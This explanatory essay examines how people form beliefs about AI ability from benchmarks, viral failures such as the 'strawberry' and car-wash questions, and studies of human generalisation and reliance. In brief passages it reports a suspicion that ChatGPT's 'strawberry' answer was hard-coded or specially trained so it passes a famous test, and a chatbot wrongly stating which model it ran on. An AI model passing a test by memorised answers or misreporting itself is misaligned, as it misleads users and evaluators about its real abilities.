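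Gans represents progress in AI as more known points. Doubling their density halves the expected squared error but leaves errors as unevenly distributed as before. On the bridge, the spans shrink to 1 and 4 metres, and the average span falls to 2.5 metres for the engineer and 3.4 metres for the walker. The walker still covers 80% of the distance on the longer spans, and the ratio between the two averages is still 1.36.

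This result depends on the new points arriving in the same pattern as the old ones. A developer could instead target the long gaps. Suppose there are two spans, of 2 and 8 metres, and one pylon is added. Placing it in the middle of the long span leaves spans of 2, 4 and 4 metres and cuts the walker's average from 6.8 to 3.6. Placing it in the middle of the short span leaves spans of 1, 1 and 8 metres and cuts the walker's average only to 6.6. The engineer's average drops to 3.3 either way, so a developer who looked only at that figure could not tell a good repair from a nearly useless one.

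Real models have sometimes improved most where they were weakest. Morris and colleagues compare Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model scored 14.25 out of 15 on a mathematics contest, up from 13.2, and 75% on a set of visual puzzles, up from 41%. Two tests can't establish a trend, but together with the rapid gains on clock reading, they suggest that the constant unevenness in Gans's basic model is not inevitable.

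### Learning where a model works

Users can learn about the gaps by trying tasks and checking the answers. In Gans's model, each check imperfectly measures the AI's reliability at one task and is informative only about tasks the user considers similar. Gans assumes a very diligent user who always tests the kind of task they are least sure about. After t tests, this user's greatest remaining uncertainty is at most proportional to γ/t, where γ is the most information t tests could provide.

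This limit falls more slowly when tasks differ in more ways, such as subject, length, format and language. In one example that fits Gans's formulas, where reliability varies fairly irregularly across tasks, halving the limit takes roughly 4 times as many tests if tasks differ in two ways and 32 times as many if they differ in eight. Someone who uses AI for one routine job could therefore learn its weak spots quickly, while someone who uses it for many kinds of tasks might take years.

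The formula gives the most uncertainty that can remain after a given number of tests, so it guarantees a minimum pace of learning. Gans calls this result a "speed limit on mastery", but the formula doesn't set a maximum pace. Ordinary users' behaviour is a better reason to think they learn slowly, since few people test a chatbot systematically and many can't check its answers.

Caution can even stop users from learning more about what a model can do. Gans shows that people who use AI only for tasks they already consider safe get no new evidence about very different tasks. Suppose a lawyer tries a model on contracts, finds a serious mistake and from then on uses it only for emails. If a later version handles contracts well, the lawyer won't discover this by using it for emails. A colleague whose first contract happened to go well would keep using the model for contracts and see the improvement,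 so the two could disagree about the model long afterward because of chance differences in their first results.

### How well the model fits real use

Gans's factor of two comes from comparing the user's experience with a benchmark that gives every gap equal weight, as if an examiner set one question for each span of the bridge. A benchmark that sampled tasks as the user meets them would give the walker's 6.8 metres, and the discrepancy would disappear.

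Gans says this too, and reviews real benchmarks. SuperGLUE, an older language test, comes close to equal weighting because it averages over its tasks regardless of how often people need each one. Chatbot Arena, where people submit their own prompts and vote for the better of two answers, is closer to actual use. However, designers choose a benchmark's categories, and these may not match a model's gaps, so averaging equally over categories may not weight the gaps equally.

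In the model, users' tasks also fall evenly along the line. But if people mostly ask about things the training data covers well, they spend most of their time on the short spans. A walker who spent 80% of the time on the 2-metre spans would average 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 = 3.2 metres, which is better than the engineer's 5, so the benchmark would be too pessimistic.

Another paper by Gans, *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), gives a condition that covers both cases. An organisation's losses from errors exceed those on the benchmark exactly when the system is worst at the tasks the organisation uses it for most. In the invented example, the model would score 67.5% on a benchmark split equally between A and B. That score understates the 89.5% the first user sees and overstates the 51% the second user sees.

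This more general version explains disagreements between users better than the bridge does. Everyone on the bridge walks the same route, so the basic model can explain why users as a group are less impressed than a benchmark would suggest. It can explain why users disagree with one another only if their stakes or experience differ.

Researchers could test the two versions by collecting real requests from several groups of users, checking the model's answers, and comparing each group's error rate with the rate on a benchmark that weights its categories equally. If the bridge analogy holds, the benchmark should understate the error rate for nearly every group. If differences in task mix matter more, it should understate the rate for some groups and overstate it for others.

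## Viral examples and news reports as evidence

People also judge AI by answers it gave to somebody else, which they see on social media and in the news. Someone chose to share each of these answers, so they are not a random sample.

Suppose a chatbot gives a billion answers a day and gets one in 10,000 badly wrong. That makes 100,000 failures a day. If users post one in 1,000 of those failures, that is about 100 posts a day. Correct answers are dull, so suppose users post only one in 10 million of them, which is also about 100 a day. Someone who knows the chatbot only from these posts sees it fail about half the time, although it is right 99.99% of the time.

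Now suppose the developer cuts the error rate to one in a million. The chatbot still fails 1,000 times a day, and about one of those failures becomes a new post. A single screenshot therefore does little to distinguish a model that fails once in 10,000 answers from one that fails once in a million. Counting posts isn't much better, because the number also rises when more people use the chatbot or when sharing its mistakes becomes fashionable.

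Some people look for AI failures on purpose. Sandlin (2026), in *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, recommends the YouTuber Husk IRL, who films himself testing ChatGPT with spelling and counting tasks and fake emergencies. Bored Panda's *57 AI Fails That Are Both Horrifying And Hilarious* (2026) features the forum r/stupidAI, where people post screenshots of AI's mistakes. Someone who tries 200 trick questions on a model that fails 2% of them will find four failures on average, and viewers rarely see the other 196 answers.

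Spectacular successes can be just as unrepresentative. If a model solves 1% of a class of hard problems and researchers give it 500 of them, the chance of at least one solution is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 99.3%. A news story about that solution may be accurate, but a reader who gives the model one similar problem has a 99% chance of seeing it fail. The solution is still an achievement, especially if a computer can easily check it and discard the failed attempts.

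A driving test from September 2026 shows how much an AI's apparent ability can depend on which attempt is reported. Slashdot's *Tech Workers Made ChatGPT Drive a Toyota Corolla* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had driven a real car around a parking lot. In the testers' own results, published in Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler's *DrivingBench*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49% of the way along a course of cones on its first attempt and finished on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 9%, 10% and 45% of the course in its three attempts. *DrivingBench* ranks models by their best result in up to three attempts. All the attempts take place in one continuous chat, so a later success may reflect learning as well as luck.

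One person can also see AI do impressive work and make basic mistakes on the same day. In February 2026, an essay by the startup founder Matt Shumer, which described the newest models as a radical advance, spread widely online. Harry McCracken reports in Fast Company's *AI is still both more and less amazing than we think* that he asked Claude Opus 4.6 to criticise the essay and found its reply insightful. The same day, the model repeatedly matched newspaper cartoonists with the wrong comic strips. Either exchange, published alone, would have been accurate but would have misled readers about the model's abilities.

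### Counting the letters in "strawberry"

By 10 August 2024, a Mastodon post in which ChatGPT counted two r's in "strawberry" had gone viral. In *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), the blogger legoktm got the same wrong answer from GPT-4o, then got the right one by asking it to write and run a short program. Later that month, TechCrunch's *Why AI can't spell 'strawberry'* (2024) reported that GPT-4o and Claude both answered two.

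People who tried the "strawberry" question themselves got mixed results. In the comments under Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), one reader reported a correct count from ChatGPT, while another got "one" from the older GPT-3.5. A third reported that Google's Gemini gave several draft answers, one of which was right. A month later, Language Log posted more transcripts from a video's comments, with a caution that some might be fake.

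Researchers soon measured how often models miscount letters. Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, picked 500 words at random and asked nine models how often a given letter occurred in each. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the other eight scored between 27% and 61%. GPT-4o made no mistakes when told to reason before answering. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024), in *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, used a stricter test that required models to count every letter in a word correctly. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the 10,000 words, and most of the eight models tested failed on more than half.

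The model in the viral posts could therefore handle more than four in five words. "Strawberry" is unusually hard because it has three r's. Fu and colleagues found that errors rose steeply for letters that occur more than once, and that most models failed on words in which a letter occurs more than twice. Rare words were no harder than common ones.

The way language models split up text can't fully explain why they miscount letters. They process text in chunks called tokens, such as "st", "raw" and "berry", rather than letter by letter, and this is the usual explanation for the mistake. But when Xu and Ma fed the models one letter at a time, the models' counting did not improve.

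Later models did better on the famous question of how many r's are in "strawberry" than on others like it. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (December 2024) reported that OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, correctly counted three, though it took about 22 seconds. By November 2025, according to *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026), the most advanced models could answer the question when asked directly, but could still fail if it was changed slightly, such as by misspelling the word with an extra r. Yet in January 2026, TechBriefly reported that ChatGPT had again answered "two", while Dataconomy got the right answer from Claude, Gemini, Grok and Copilot.

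On 28 April 2026, OpenAI announced that "at long last" ChatGPT could count the r's in "strawberry". Users responded by trying "cranberry", which also has three. TechRadar's *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass the simple … test* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 got "strawberry" right but counted two r's in "cranberry". 9to5Google's *ChatGPT finally knows how many ‘R’s are in ‘strawberry’* reported repeated answers of one for "cranberry" and raised the suspicion that OpenAI had hard-coded the "strawberry" answer. Extra training on the famous question could produce the same pattern, and either way "strawberry" was no longer a useful test of whether ChatGPT could count letters.

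In September 2026, Husk posted a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode insisted that "seventeen" has three e's, when it has four. Landymore (2026) reports in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* that the chatbot also said it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied that an older model, GPT-Live-1, had answered without passing the question to a stronger one. The video is therefore evidence about the voice product, not about GPT-6, and a chatbot's statement about which model it runs on is poor evidence of which model failed.

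### Walking or driving to the car wash

The second case began on 15 February 2026, when a Mastodon user named Kévin asked four chat assistants whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* reports that sceptics on social media took the answers as proof that AI isn't intelligent, while defenders blamed the question for being unclear.

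Within days, the software company Opper put the question to 53 models. *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* (Wunderlich, 2026) reports that 11 recommended driving on a single try. Opper then asked each model ten more times. Five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, were right every time. Another 33, including GPT-5.2, were wrong every time, and the remaining 15 varied.

Wunderlich writes that the results got worse with repetition, but the overall success rate fell only from 21% on the single try to 20% over the 530 repeats. The repeats mainly showed which individual results had been flukes. Perplexity's Sonar model correctly recommended driving on the single try, on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution, but it was wrong on all ten repeats.

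Opper also had the polling service Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose driving. That was better than 46 of the 53 models (the post says 48, but its own figures give 46). The result also partly supports the defenders, since more than a quarter of people answered wrong when given only two buttons and no context.

The wording around the question strongly affected how often the models answered correctly. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports 20 trials per condition on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model never answered the bare question correctly, but it was right 85% of the time when instructed to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering. A follow-up on Claude Sonnet 4.6, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), found that similar instructions produced correct answers in 100 out of 100 trials when used alone,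 but in between 0% and 30% of trials when they were part of a long prompt of the kind companies use in products.

OpenAI's April announcement covered the car wash too. 9to5Google found that ChatGPT now answered correctly, but TechRadar still got the answer to walk from GPT-5.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same answer, while Gemini and Grok answered that the car had to come along. Because answers vary between runs, two reporters who each ask once can easily get different results.

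A model that consistently gives the correct advice to drive when a car needs washing might simply have learned that driving is the safe answer to such questions, as Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Says Walk*. They suggest checking for this by also asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card, for which walking is fine. They wrote 100 such pairs of everyday scenarios. In one version, an unstated condition rules out the tempting choice, and in the other, a small edit removes that condition. The table gives results, in per cent, for four of the ten models they tested in July 2026.

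| | Right choice when the condition applied | Acted as if it applied when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92 | 31 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80 | 39 |
| Human raters | 96 | 10 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored best in the first column but ranked fourth of the ten when both columns counted. The human figures somewhat overstate human performance, because the researchers kept only scenarios on which their raters largely agreed.

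The original fault also remained. When an object had to be at the destination, as at the car wash, GPT-5.4 chose correctly only 47% of the time. Asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres fitted, the average model correctly chose driving 46% of the time. An IBM scientist had said that people could no longer reproduce the car-wash failure because models had learned the example from Reddit. That may be true of the exact question even if the fault remains for similar ones. None of the ten models belongs to the newer GPT-6 or Claude Fable families, so the figures don't show how those perform.

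Li and colleagues also varied the distance in a test of seven models whose weights are public. Six recommended walking to a car wash 100 metres away and switched to driving only at some point between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. Their preference for walking weakened with distance in much the same way when the destination was a coffee shop. The models were somewhat more likely to recommend driving at every distance when the car was needed at the destination, but they should have recommended it every time.

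### Single failures and systematic tests

Much of the coverage of the car wash test relied on reporters trying it themselves. MotorBiscuit's *The viral car wash test is exposing a hilarious blind spot* asked ChatGPT the question and remarked that such failures had convinced many people that machines won't take their jobs entirely. One answer about a car wash shows how ChatGPT responded that time, but it is very weak evidence about employment.

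Journalists can also test AI systematically. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a study published by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025, journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news. They graded about 3,000 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Because they counted good answers as well as bad ones, they could calculate how often problems occurred, which is impossible from a collection of screenshots.

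The headline figure is easy to misread because it combines different kinds of problems and different assistants. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading references, affected 31% of answers, and major accuracy problems affected 20%. Gemini did far worse than the rest, with significant problems in 76% of its answers. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 35%. The graders also worked for news organisations, which compete with AI assistants for audiences and may hold them to a strict standard of sourcing. The answers date from the middle of 2025, and the companies have since replaced the models that produced them.

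If a company claims that its model never makes a certain mistake, one verified example disproves the claim, but no number of successes can prove it. A model that answered the car-wash question correctly ten times out of ten might still fail fairly often, since a model with a 74% chance of success on each try would get ten in a row about one time in 20. Verifying a failure requires the exact prompt, the model, the date and the whole conversation, since an earlier message could have told the chatbot to give a wrong answer.

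Anecdotes can also show researchers where to look. GPT-4o scored 85% on MMLU, a broad benchmark of exam questions, but no one could have predicted from that score that it would miscount the letters in "strawberry". Viral posts about the error prompted Xu and Ma to measure it, just as the car wash question led Li and colleagues to a class of errors. The posts were a good reason to run these tests but could not provide the error rates themselves.

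### How coverage changes beliefs

Reports of AI failures often describe the software as if it were a person. In Landymore's article on the "seventeen" video, the chatbot "snaps", "sulks" and tries to "gaslight" the user. Critics worry that such language leads readers to overestimate what AI can do. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) cite several studies that found that human-like descriptions recur in research papers and media coverage. They also ran an experiment to see whether the wording matters.

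The researchers recruited American adults online between January and May 2026 and gave most of them seven or eight pages of articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests films and products. Half of these readers got a version with language that made the systems sound human, and half got the same content in plainer terms. For example, people given the first version read that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the second version used the phrase "the mechanisms behind them". A smaller fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading. After excluding people who failed a comprehension test, the researchers had 815 participants, 97 of whom had read the articles on risk.

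The wording made little difference. The researchers compared changes on 13 measures, including who is to blame for harm caused by AI and whether AI will match doctors and teachers. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 measures and was inconclusive on the one about teachers. For language models alone, the evidence weakly supported an effect on the teacher measure, favoured no effect on seven others and was inconclusive on the remaining five.

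Readers of the articles about risk came to see AI's effect on society as less positive and had less confidence in safety testing. The data were about 147,000 times more probable if opinions about AI's effect on society had shifted than if they had not. For safety testing the ratio was 37, but the researchers asked different questions before and after, which could explain part of that change. The evidence favoured little or no change in opinions on whether AI would replace human workers. An alarming article can evidently worsen people's view of AI's effects without changing how capable they think it is.

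These results come from a single reading session, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that repeated exposure could have effects they did not detect. The experiment also tested the wording of explanatory articles. Participants were not shown a striking failure or asked how likely AI was to succeed at particular tasks, so the experiment does not establish how much a viral clip changes beliefs about AI's abilities.

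Older research suggests that a vivid example can outweigh a warning that it is unusual. In 1980 the psychologists Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett showed people a videotaped interview with a supposed prison guard who seemed either humane or brutal. Viewers of the humane guard thought better of prison guards in general than viewers of the brutal one did, even when the experimenters had told them he was not typical. If people treat chatbots the same way, labeling a clip of a failure as rare would do little to correct the impression it leaves. Most of those viewers had probably never met a prison guard, though, while many people who watch a chatbot fail have used one themselves.

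## How people generalise from one answer to other questions

People usually see a model answer only a few questions before they decide what else to use it for. A business owner who wants help with customer emails won't find a benchmark for that job, and may judge the model by how well it summarised some meeting notes. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) argue in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* that a model's success in practice therefore depends on both which questions it can answer and which ones people choose to give it.

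### Fixed questions and chosen questions

Let x be a question and f a model, and let t(x, f) be 1 if the model answers the question correctly and 0 if it doesn't. On a benchmark, each question has a fixed share p(x), and the model's score is

Σ p(x) · t(x, f)

where Σ means adding up over all questions. In practice people decide what to ask, and their choices may depend on the model. If h(x | f) is the share of question x among everything people give to model f, its success rate in use is

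Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f)

Improving a model raises t for some questions, but it can also change h, because people impressed by the new model may give it different tasks.

People ask AI about some tasks far more often than others. Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, sorted a sample of Claude.ai conversations from November 2025 into more than 3,000 work tasks. The ten most common tasks made up 24% of the conversations, and fixing errors in software alone made up 6%.

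Vafa and colleagues use a mathematical example to show how a model can be at least as good as another on every question and still have a lower success rate in use. Model A answers every arithmetic question correctly but no others. Model B also answers every arithmetic question correctly, and it can do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which people learn first. On a test with equal numbers of all three kinds of question, A would score 33% and B would score 67%. A user who tries A would correctly conclude that it can only do arithmetic, ask it only arithmetic questions and get 100% correct answers. After seeing B solve a multivariable problem, the same user would assume it can do all mathematics, ask it equal numbers of all three kinds of question and get 67% correct answers.

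The same reversal is possible for almost any two models where one can answer everything the other can. To prove this, Vafa and colleagues imagine users who give the better model only a question it gets wrong and the weaker model only a question it gets right, so the better model scores 0 and the weaker one scores 1. Real users don't choose questions this way, so the proof shows only that a ranking on a fixed test cannot guarantee the same ranking in use. Experiments are needed to find out whether people's real choices reverse the ranking.

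A lower success rate also doesn't always make a model less useful, because the rate doesn't count questions the user never asks. In the example, B's user gets calculus answers that A's user doesn't. Suppose a correct answer has a value of 1, a wrong answer −c and not asking 0. For one question of each kind, A's total is 1 and B's is 2 − c. B is the worse choice only if a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. That is plausible for a drug dose, but much less so for a list of ideas that the user will read through anyway.

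*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) gives a medical example. People may assume that a model which detects pneumonia well on chest scans is good at diagnosis in general, though it may fail on rarer diseases or on scans from different groups of patients. Users here choose whether to rely on the AI for each question, and may choose badly, whereas in Gans's basic model they could only accept or reject it for everything.

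### The survey

Vafa and colleagues defined the human generalisation function, b(x | x′, f), to study how people make these choices. The function gives how strongly a person believes that model f will answer question x correctly after the person has seen its answer to another question, x′. Subtracting how strongly the person believed this before seeing the answer gives the change that the answer caused.

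Participants in the online survey first read a question and estimated how likely a large language model was to answer it correctly. They then saw a language model's answer to a different question and could revise their estimate. Each person did this for 15 pairs of questions and received a flat fee of $2.50, with no bonus for accuracy. The questions came from 57 subjects in the MMLU exam benchmark and 22 tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, a collection meant to be difficult for language models. The final dataset has 18,972 examples across these 79 tasks.

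Most randomly chosen pairs did not change anyone's belief. This is often reasonable, since knowing about a television sitcom has little to do with arithmetic, but a random survey would have wasted most of its questions. The researchers therefore ran the survey in seven stages and, after each one, trained a small language model, BERT, to predict which pairs would change beliefs. They drew most of the next stage's pairs from the top tenth of its predictions. For a final test, they collected at least eight responses to each of 492 pairs. The majority response was a changed belief for 43% of these pairs.

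BERT predicted the changes fairly well. The measure was the AUC, the chance that a program scores a random pair that changed beliefs higher than a random pair that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A baseline that used only whether the model had answered x′ correctly had an AUC of 0.60. Adding whether the two questions came from the same task raised this to 0.69, and BERT, which also used the text of both questions, reached 0.81. People must therefore share some habits of generalisation that go beyond sorting questions by subject. The AUC would probably be lower for random pairs, because the researchers took the test pairs from the top and bottom 1% of predictions and left out the doubtful cases in between.

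Explaining their reasoning, one participant wrote, "This question is just math, it should know". Another thought the model had a database of questions it had already answered, similar to the common belief that chatbots look up exact answers. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) found in experiments with mathematics problems that people also consider how hard a question would be for a human.

Wrong answers changed beliefs more often than right ones. Vafa and colleagues used BERT to predict the responses to 10,000 random pairs of questions, and the predicted chance of a change averaged 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.32 after a right one. The survey responses followed the same pattern. Both numbers are probably too high for random pairs, because BERT was trained mostly on pairs chosen as likely to change beliefs, but the difference is still informative.

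This difference does not have to be a bias against AI. Suppose someone thinks a model has an 80% chance of answering x′ correctly. If their beliefs are consistent, the possible changes in their belief about x must cancel out on average before they see the answer:

0.8 × (rise after a right answer) = 0.2 × (fall after a wrong answer)

The fall must therefore be four times as large as the rise. A right answer might raise the belief by 2 percentage points, which a participant may not bother to report, while a wrong answer would lower it by 8. People who expect a model to succeed should change their belief more after a wrong answer than after a right one.

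### Comparing people with models

Generalising in this way seems to work better for judging people than for judging language models. In a smaller survey, Vafa and colleagues used only high-school chemistry questions and simple logic puzzles, and told participants that each answer came from either a person or an AI, but not which. They grouped participants' estimates of the chance of a correct answer into three bands: below 30%, from 30% to 70%, and above 70%. When the answers came from people, accuracy rose with each band. The relationship was less clear for language models, which were wrong more often than people when participants were confident of a correct answer.

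Participants did not know whose answers they were judging, so their opinions of AI cannot explain the difference. The difference fits Rambachan's explanation in MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024) that models lack the patterns of expertise people have. However, the comparison covered only two tasks and 585 pairs, and only 15 people supplied the human answers.

The main survey also contains examples of failed generalisation. In one, participants saw Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, correctly track players swapping positions in a football match. They became more confident that it would solve a second puzzle of the same kind, but it got that puzzle wrong even though the wording was almost identical. The model also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but could not pick out which of two short stories described an obvious wrong. *This human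 study did not involve human subjects* (2026) warns researchers of the same problem. A model that can define "metaphor" may be poor at recognising metaphors, a pattern Mancoridis and colleagues named "potemkin understanding" in 2025.

### GPT-4 and the cost of errors

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether more capable models fit people's expectations better. They gave eight models the same questions and scored how well people's beliefs matched the results. If b is the belief that the model will answer correctly, a pair scores b when the answer is right and α(1 − b) when it is wrong, where α sets the weight on wrong answers. Weighted accuracy is the average score over many pairs divided by the highest possible average, so it lies between 0 and 1.

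The number α sets how much wrong answers matter. Someone who gains 1 from a right answer and loses α from a wrong one should use the model only if b is at least α(1 − b), which is the same as

b ≥ α/(1 + α)

If α is 1, the threshold is 50%. If one wrong answer cancels out the value of 9 right ones, the threshold is 90%, and if it cancels out the value of 99, the threshold is 99%. The table gives weighted accuracy at four thresholds for five of the eight models.

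| Model | 50% | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.386 | 0.382 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| Mistral Instruct (7B) | 0.517 | 0.393 | 0.387 | 0.384 |
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |

GPT-4 had the best score of all eight models when right and wrong answers counted equally, but the worst at the strictest threshold, where the small model Alpaca had the best. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can give people false confidence, so a more capable model can do worse on the questions people choose for it when mistakes have serious consequences.

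The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than the reversal suggests. GPT-4 still led at the 90% threshold, so it fell behind only when a wrong answer subtracted more from the score than nine right answers added. With another scoring method, which penalises confident mistakes more heavily, it led even at 95% and came last only at 99%. The gap between GPT-4 and Alpaca at 99% was 0.013. The researchers estimated the scores from 500 pairs of questions and gave no margins of error, so chance may explain some or all of the gap.

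The gap is also small in practical terms. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on the questions a model got wrong, and it is close to the average of 1 − b for those questions. On average, people therefore gave GPT-4 a little over a 62% chance of success on the questions it failed, compared with about 61% for Alpaca. A user who needs to be 99% sure would not rely on either model with beliefs near 62%. People had slightly more misplaced confidence in GPT-4, but the result does not show that cautious users would suffer more errors with it.

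These beliefs about GPT-4 and Alpaca were calculated from BERT's predictions and survey averages, not stated by people. In this calculation, the only thing about a model that could affect beliefs was whether it had answered x′ correctly. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, so people were predicted to be more confident in its other answers, including the wrong ones. The same would tend to happen with any more accurate model unless people could foresee where it would fail.

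Participants also judged an unnamed language model from a single answer, whereas real users know they are using ChatGPT or Claude, have heard about it and may have used it for months. Vafa and colleagues note that they did not study how people combine several answers or how they differ from one another. All eight models are now at least about three years old. No one seems to have repeated the full study with models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether today's best models would produce the same reversal.

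### Evidence from people's choices

Other experiments have tested parts of the argument with money at stake. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw a diagram. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win 50 cents if it drew the right diagram. Bids averaged 27 cents among people who had seen one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, so people act on what they have seen a model do. Biswas (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people's beliefs about an AI carry over even when the kind of task changes.

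An older experiment comes closest to showing a more accurate AI doing harm. In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) hired online workers to play a game of judging whether objects were defective, with an AI recommending an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation, lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one, and earned nothing for working out the answer themselves. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every recommendation would earn 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 16 = 0 cents on average. Workers could make money only by learning which objects the AI tended to get wrong, such as blue squares.

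Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. For some players, the new version made no new kinds of error (it might now fail only on small blue squares, for example), and they did better than before. For others, it started failing on objects it used to get right. These players did worse than those whose AI had stayed at 80%, because what they had learned was now partly wrong. The experiment measured behaviour rather than predicted belief, so it is stronger evidence than the GPT-4 scores. But the updated AI was better only on average, so the experiment does not test a model that is at least as good on every question.

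*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), a review of a research programme on explaining AI, describes a strategy game in which researchers made the AI stop fighting in certain situations, such as when an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood this rule could keep the AI working by luring enemies out of that corner. The review suggests that people may do better with a simpler, less capable AI if its behaviour is more consistent.

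*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) derives the same paradox in a different way. Its theory is about decisions that depend on personal preferences, such as how much to invest or give away. Suppose a default choice made without studying the options has an expected loss of 1, and an AI's choice always misses the best one by 2.2, for a loss of 2.2² = 4.84. A user who thinks the miss is half that size expects a loss of 1.1² = 1.21, which is still more than 1, so the user rightly keeps to the default or studies the options.

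Now the developer improves the AI so that it misses by 1.8. The user expects a loss of 0.9² = 0.81 and lets the AI decide whenever the effort of studying the options would outweigh that loss. The true loss is 1.8² = 3.24, so the user is worse off even though the AI has improved on every problem. Someone with accurate beliefs would have turned down both versions.

He and colleagues also tested whether people make this kind of mistake. In January 2025, 300 Americans made choices in nine economic problems, such as how many tokens to bet or give to a stranger. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf, and earned 10 cents for each prediction close to GPT-4o's average choice. In every problem, the average prediction was much closer to the human average than to the AI's. The participants never handed a decision to the AI, so the experiment supports the theory's assumption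 about beliefs but doesn't test its prediction that improvement can hurt.

Data from real use suggest, by contrast, that people choose tasks well. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.5's results on a fixed set of tasks from the research organisation METR with its results in conversations on Claude.ai. The model succeeded half the time on METR tasks that take people about 2 hours, and on Claude.ai tasks that take them about 19 hours. Part of the explanation is that users bring tasks they expect Claude to manage, which would raise its success rate.

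Users also split long jobs into steps and correct the model along the way, and the comparison does not separate the effect of that help from the effect of their choice of tasks. Appel and colleagues had Claude assess the conversations, so mistakes that neither Claude nor the user noticed could count as successes. The success rate also leaves out tasks that Claude could have done but nobody gave it.

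Even when the questions are fixed, people's results can differ from a model's test score. In *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025), users answered 396 MMLU questions by talking to one of two language models. The models' accuracy when tested alone did not predict the accuracy of users working with them. The formula for success in use omits this effect because it accounts for which questions people ask but not for how their wording differs from the benchmark's.

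Rambachan told MIT that people may get better at predicting language models by using them more. He and his colleagues found no evidence that participants with more AI experience predicted GPT-4o's economic choices more accurately, though people don't usually ask chatbots to make such choices. In Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), however, people who had used Claude for longer attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to get successful responses. They may have learned what Claude does well or how to phrase their requests, but the pattern could also arise if people who got poor results early on stopped using it.

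## How an impression from one task carries over to the next

People who use a chatbot regularly often give it quite different tasks, such as correcting an essay and then planning a weekend trip. If the corrections were good, they may expect the travel plan to be good too, even if the model is much worse at planning trips.

Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju tested this with 240 American adults and a simulated AI assistant. Participants did three tasks of ten questions each, in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day trip and answering questions about images. The researchers scripted the assistant's answers so that it was right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel questions and 90% of the image questions. On each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer, and then saw both the assistant's answer and the correct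 one. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely the assistant was to get the next question right. They also gave this rating at the start of each task, before seeing how the assistant did on it.

Participants whose opinion of the assistant was 10 points higher at the end of one task tended to start the next with an opinion 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical method. The researchers conclude that people carry an overall impression of an AI from one task to the next.

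Part of this pattern arises because some people think well of AI whatever it does, so they give high ratings at the end of one task and the start of the next even if nothing carries over. Before the experiment, participants rated their general trust in automation on a scale from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with a starting belief about 8 points higher. When the researchers removed lasting differences between people by comparing each participant's ratings only with their own, a final belief 10 points higher predicted a starting belief just 0.4 points higher on the next task, which could easily be chance.

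However, that check probably understates carry-over. Suppose someone happens to start the second task with an unusually high rating. Because beliefs change slowly, this person will tend to end the second task with a high rating too, then start the third at their usual level. That drop looks like the opposite of carry-over and can hide actual carry-over.

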